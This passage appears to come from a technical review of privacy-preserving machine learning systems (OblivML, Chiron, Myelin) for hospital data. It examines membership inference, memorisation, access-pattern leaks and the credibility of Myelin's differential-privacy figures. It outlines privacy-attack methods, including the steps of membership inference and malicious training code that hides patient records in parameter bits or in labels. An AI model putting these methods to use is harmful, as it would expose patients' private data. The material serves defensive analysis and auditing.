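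If training uses a fixed order and a fixed random seed, two cloud companies could test for interference by running the same job on identical hardware and comparing hashes of the finished models. If the software always performs its arithmetic in the same order, the hashes should match, and a difference would show that something had interfered with one of the runs. For training without a fixed order, researchers would have to carry out the delay attack on a complete system in real enclaves and see whether the customer's accuracy test detects it.

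## What does the finished model give away?

A trained model contains information about its training records, so a system that withstands every attack described so far could still expose patients' data. OblivML, Chiron and Myelin deal with this leak differently, depending on who receives the model.

| System | Who can use the model | Protection against leaks from the model | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
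| OblivML | All the data owners | None | One owner attacks the model or passes it on |
| Chiron | The single data owner | Nobody else can query it | The owner gives others access |
| Myelin | A company that supplied no data | Noise during training | Too little noise, or an error in calculating it |

OblivML suits five hospitals that accept whatever they can learn about one another's patients from the shared model. If they give the model to a sixth hospital, OblivML does not limit what that hospital can learn about their patients. Hunt and colleagues assume that the data's owner and the model's user are the same, so Chiron offers no such protection to a hospital that wants to sell access to its model. Myelin is designed for that case, but if only the five hospitals used the model, the noise Myelin adds might reduce accuracy for little benefit.

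Myelin's guarantee also applies only to single records. If a patient has ten records in the dataset, ε = 4 per record becomes ε = 40 for the patient. It doesn't hide facts about a whole hospital either, such as an unusually high death rate, because thousands of records reflect them.

### Accidental leaks

Models often give more confident answers about records they trained on than about new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a model trained only on intensive-care patients, a positive result would reveal that the person had been in intensive care.

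Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, needed only the ability to query the model:

1. The attacker trains several imitation models on similar data, so it knows which records each one used.
2. It collects the imitation models' answers for records they trained on and for records they did not.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart.
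4. It queries the real model about a person and applies the classifier to the answer.

Random guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 94% of the time for models trained on shopping records with Google's service, and 74% of the time with Amazon's. It was right more than 70% of the time for a model trained on Texas hospital stays.

An attacker can sometimes recover the training records themselves. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites attacks that extracted training text from a language model and reconstructed training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Larger models can memorise much more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely. Famous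 books appear many times in such a model's training data, so this doesn't show that a model would memorise a discharge letter it saw once. But hospital notes contain a lot of copied text, and training usually passes over each document several times.

Differential privacy limits all these attacks. If an attacker wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the people who were not in the data, it can correctly flag at most

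$$e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

of those who were. With ε = 4 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is about 55%. With ε = 1 it is 2.7%. Real attacks usually achieve less than the limit, but ε = 4 alone doesn't rule out a fairly successful one.

### Deliberate leaks

A hostile provider can write training code that makes a model memorise records. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies the case where the provider cannot watch the code run but later gets access to the model.

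If the provider receives the parameters, its code can hide records in their least significant bits. A parameter is usually 32 bits long, and overwriting the last 16 changes its value by less than 1%. The VGG9 network from the Chiron and Myelin experiments has 2.3 million parameters, so this would make room for 4.6 MB, or about 1,500 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images.

A provider that can only query the model can instead have its code add made-up inputs to the training data, with labels that encode real records. The model memorises these labels along with its normal task. The provider later generates the same inputs again, queries the model with them and decodes the records from its answers. With ten classes, each answer carries about 3.3 bits, so extracting one CIFAR-10 image would take about 7,400 queries.

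Song and colleagues tested such methods on image classification, face recognition and text analysis. The models remained accurate at their normal tasks, but the researchers could extract parts of the training data from them. Testing their accuracy on withheld records would therefore probably not expose the attack.

Song and Shmatikov also co-wrote the Chiron paper, which cites this attack. Chiron's sandbox doesn't prevent it, because the provider's code sets the rule for updating the parameters and prepares the training batches. Chiron protects against it by denying the provider access to the finished model. If the hospital later lets the provider query the model, even just to fix a fault, the provider can retrieve whatever its code has hidden there.

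Myelin's privacy bound applies even to a network designed to memorise data, as long as each gradient depends on only one record.

### Are Myelin's accuracy figures credible?

Hynes and colleagues report that differential privacy with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ lowered ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.6 percentage points, to 90.8%. Later researchers using more elaborate methods have lost far more accuracy.

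De and colleagues reached 73.5% at the same ε and δ without extra data. They trained wide networks with large batches and averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies of the image. The best earlier result they cite is 71.7%, with a weaker guarantee of ε = 7.5. So four years after Myelin, the published record was 19 points below the accuracy of Myelin's ResNet-32, at almost twice the ε.

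In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023), Tang, Panda and colleagues first trained a network on computer-generated patterns, which contain no private information. This raised accuracy at ε = 4 to 81.88%. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026), Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues still call that method the state of the art for CIFAR-10 without pretraining on real images. The newer training method in *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) is only slightly better than standard private training when ε is above 1.

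*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.17%, but its method protects only the images. It treats the labels as public, and in the hospitals' case the labels are the diagnoses.

| Method | Accuracy at ε = 4 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Myelin, ResNet-32 | 90.8% | No other data mentioned |
| Myelin, VGG9 | 84.4% | No other data mentioned |
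| De and colleagues | 73.5% | No other data |
| Tang and colleagues | 81.88% | Pretraining on generated patterns |
| Rao and colleagues | 88.17% | Labels not protected |
| De and colleagues | 96.1% | Pretraining on ImageNet photographs |

Tang and colleagues also list 88.9% for De and colleagues' method with clipping but no noise. Myelin's ResNet-32 supposedly does better even with noise. A different network might explain a few points of difference, but hardly 17. The Myelin paper gives too little detail to explain its figures, as it states neither the clipping bound nor the amount of noise used.

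Mistakenly putting ε = 4 into the noise formula at every step, instead of treating it as the total for the whole run, would not explain the gap. If the program adds the noise once per lot and hides its random choice of records, a rough calculation gives a total ε of 4 to 5 for VGG9's 40 passes and about 6 for ResNet-32's 75, and De and colleagues reached only 81.4% even at ε = 8. If Myelin adds noise to every record's gradient, as the paper describes, the high accuracy is even harder to explain.

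Allowing ε = 4 for each pass would be a larger mistake. Hynes and colleagues say they spread the privacy budget evenly across the passes, so they apparently meant 4 as the total. If the code allowed 4 per pass, it would add only about half the necessary noise, and simply adding up the passes would give a total ε of 160 for VGG9.

Batch normalization, a common technique that adjusts each value in a network according to that value's average and spread across the batch, is another possible cause. Suppose three patients in a batch have the values 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting their average, 4, gives −2, 0 and 2. If the third patient's value were 60, the average would be 22 and the results would be −20, −18 and 38. The third patient's value therefore affects the other two patients' results, and so their gradients.

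With batch normalization, clipping no longer limits one patient's influence to a single gradient. In a batch of 128, one patient could affect all 128 gradients, so the calculated noise could be far too small. For this reason, Mokhtari and colleagues call batch normalization incompatible with the standard method of private training. Hunt and colleagues used it in Chiron's VGG9. Hynes and colleagues say they took their VGG9 from Chiron and don't mention replacing batch normalization. If they kept it, their privacy guarantee is invalid. But batch normalization doesn't remove noise from the gradients, so it may not explain the high accuracy by itself.

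Mokhtari and colleagues warn that it is "notoriously easy" to make mistakes in privacy proofs, and their public leaderboard marks results as unverified until someone has reproduced them. Someone could check Myelin's figures without an enclave by training the same networks on an ordinary machine with a standard privacy library and no batch normalization. Until then, the results of De and colleagues and Tang and colleagues are a better guide to the accuracy to expect from private training.

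Differential privacy may reduce performance more on medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues trained models to grade eye disease from about 35,000 retinal photographs. Guessing scores about 50 on their measure, and the best model without privacy scored 95.1. At ε = 3, their best model without pretraining scored 66.4, and pretraining on ImageNet raised the score to 79.2. The hospitals could pretrain on ordinary GPUs, because public photographs don't need an enclave, and use the protected machine only for their own records.

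### When the host knows who was in each batch

Myelin's privacy calculation relies on keeping secret which records are sampled, but the host may see which records the enclave fetches. Making the program data-oblivious doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a program picks one of 100 patients at random and publishes whether that patient had sepsis, with the published answer correct three times out of four and the opposite otherwise. If nobody knows which patient it picked, ε is only about 0.02. If the host sees the program fetch record 37, ε for that patient is about 1.1.

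The program picks record 37 with the same probability whatever the diagnoses are, so its access pattern alone reveals nothing about them. The published answer alone reveals very little about any one patient, but someone who has both the answer and the access pattern learns much more.

*An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors*, by Allen and colleagues, closes this gap with a definition that covers both together. A program $\mathcal{A}$ is obliviously differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ of the same size that differ in one record, every set $O$ of outputs and every set $S$ of access patterns,

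$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in (O, S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in (O, S)] + \delta.$$

The definition allows the access pattern to reveal a little, as long as the pattern and the output together stay within the bound, and this can save work. Suppose the data contain 5 cases of sepsis and 8 of pneumonia. An ordinary program that counts diagnoses updates the matching counter for each patient. By watching which counter is updated, the host can learn the exact counts even if the program adds noise before publishing them.

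Allen and colleagues add the noise to the data instead. The program might start with 20 fake records for each diagnosis and adjust them by random noise of 1 and −2, giving 21 fake sepsis records and 18 fake pneumonia records. It shuffles all the records obliviously and counts them. The host sees 26 updates to each counter, apart from extra dummy updates that keep the total constant. The program then subtracts 20 from each count and publishes 6 and 6, so the host learns only what the program publishes.

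#### Does Myelin keep its batches secret?

Hynes and colleagues describe each lot as a random sample, but they also say that the enclave fetches a fixed-size chunk from every hospital in each round. They don't say who chooses the records, and the guarantee depends on it:

- If the enclave reads each hospital's file in order, the host knows every batch.
- If the enclave asks for random records from files on the host's disks, the host can see which locations it reads. This access pattern doesn't depend on the records' contents, but it still reveals the batches.
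- If each hospital draws a fresh random sample on its own computer and sends it encrypted, the host can't tell which records are in it.

The third method meets the secrecy assumption, but chunks of equal size still protect patients unequally. If each hospital sends 200 records per round, a patient in a hospital with 1,000 records has a 20% chance of being included, compared with 1% in a hospital with 20,000. A step that would have ε = 1 if the batch were known has an ε of about 0.3 for the first patient and 0.02 for the second. A privacy calculation that uses the average chance would understate the risk for patients in small hospitals.

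The differential privacy guarantee would be much weaker if the attacker knew which examples were in each batch. Training for 40 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,024 images, with a total ε of 4, requires noise of about 1.3 times the clipping bound at each step if the batches are secret and about 6.8 times if the attacker knows them. If the attacker knew the batches and the noise stayed at 1.3 times the bound, ε would rise to about 32, which is practically no guarantee.

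Like standard privacy accounting, these calculations assume that the attacker also sees the model after every training step. Myelin keeps the intermediate models in the enclave, so the actual leak may be smaller, but the standard calculation can't show by how much.

The danger also depends on whether the company and the host collude, because the company has the finished model but only the host sees the access pattern that reveals the batches. Allen and colleagues point out that if the two collude, renting a cloud machine is equivalent to letting the company run the enclave on its own premises, an arrangement Myelin allows. The hospitals could prevent the leak by using Sasy and Ohrimenko's oblivious sampling.

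### An audit in which the host and the user collude

Researchers can test a privacy guarantee by attacking it. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) describes an audit that trains 500 models with a chosen record and 500 without it. The auditor tries to tell the two groups apart and uses the error rates to calculate a lower bound on ε. If the auditor flagged about 40% of the models trained with the record and none of those trained without it, a true ε of 4 or less would be very unlikely.

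For Myelin, the auditor should act as both the company and the host. It should run the attack with the finished parameters and everything the host can record, including which data the enclave fetched, which memory pages it touched and how long each step took, then repeat the attack with the parameters alone. If the host's records make the attack much more successful, the system is leaking information that its privacy calculation doesn't account for. Hynes and colleagues report no audit of either kind.

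Such an audit takes a lot of computing. At the speed reported for Myelin, training VGG9 takes about four and a half hours, so 1,000 runs would occupy one machine for about six months. An auditor can instead put thousands of artificial records into a single run and guess which ones the program used. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* reproduces an audit of this kind with 5,000 artificial records. Using a single run would cut the time to a few hours, although a failed attack still wouldn't prove that the guarantee holds.
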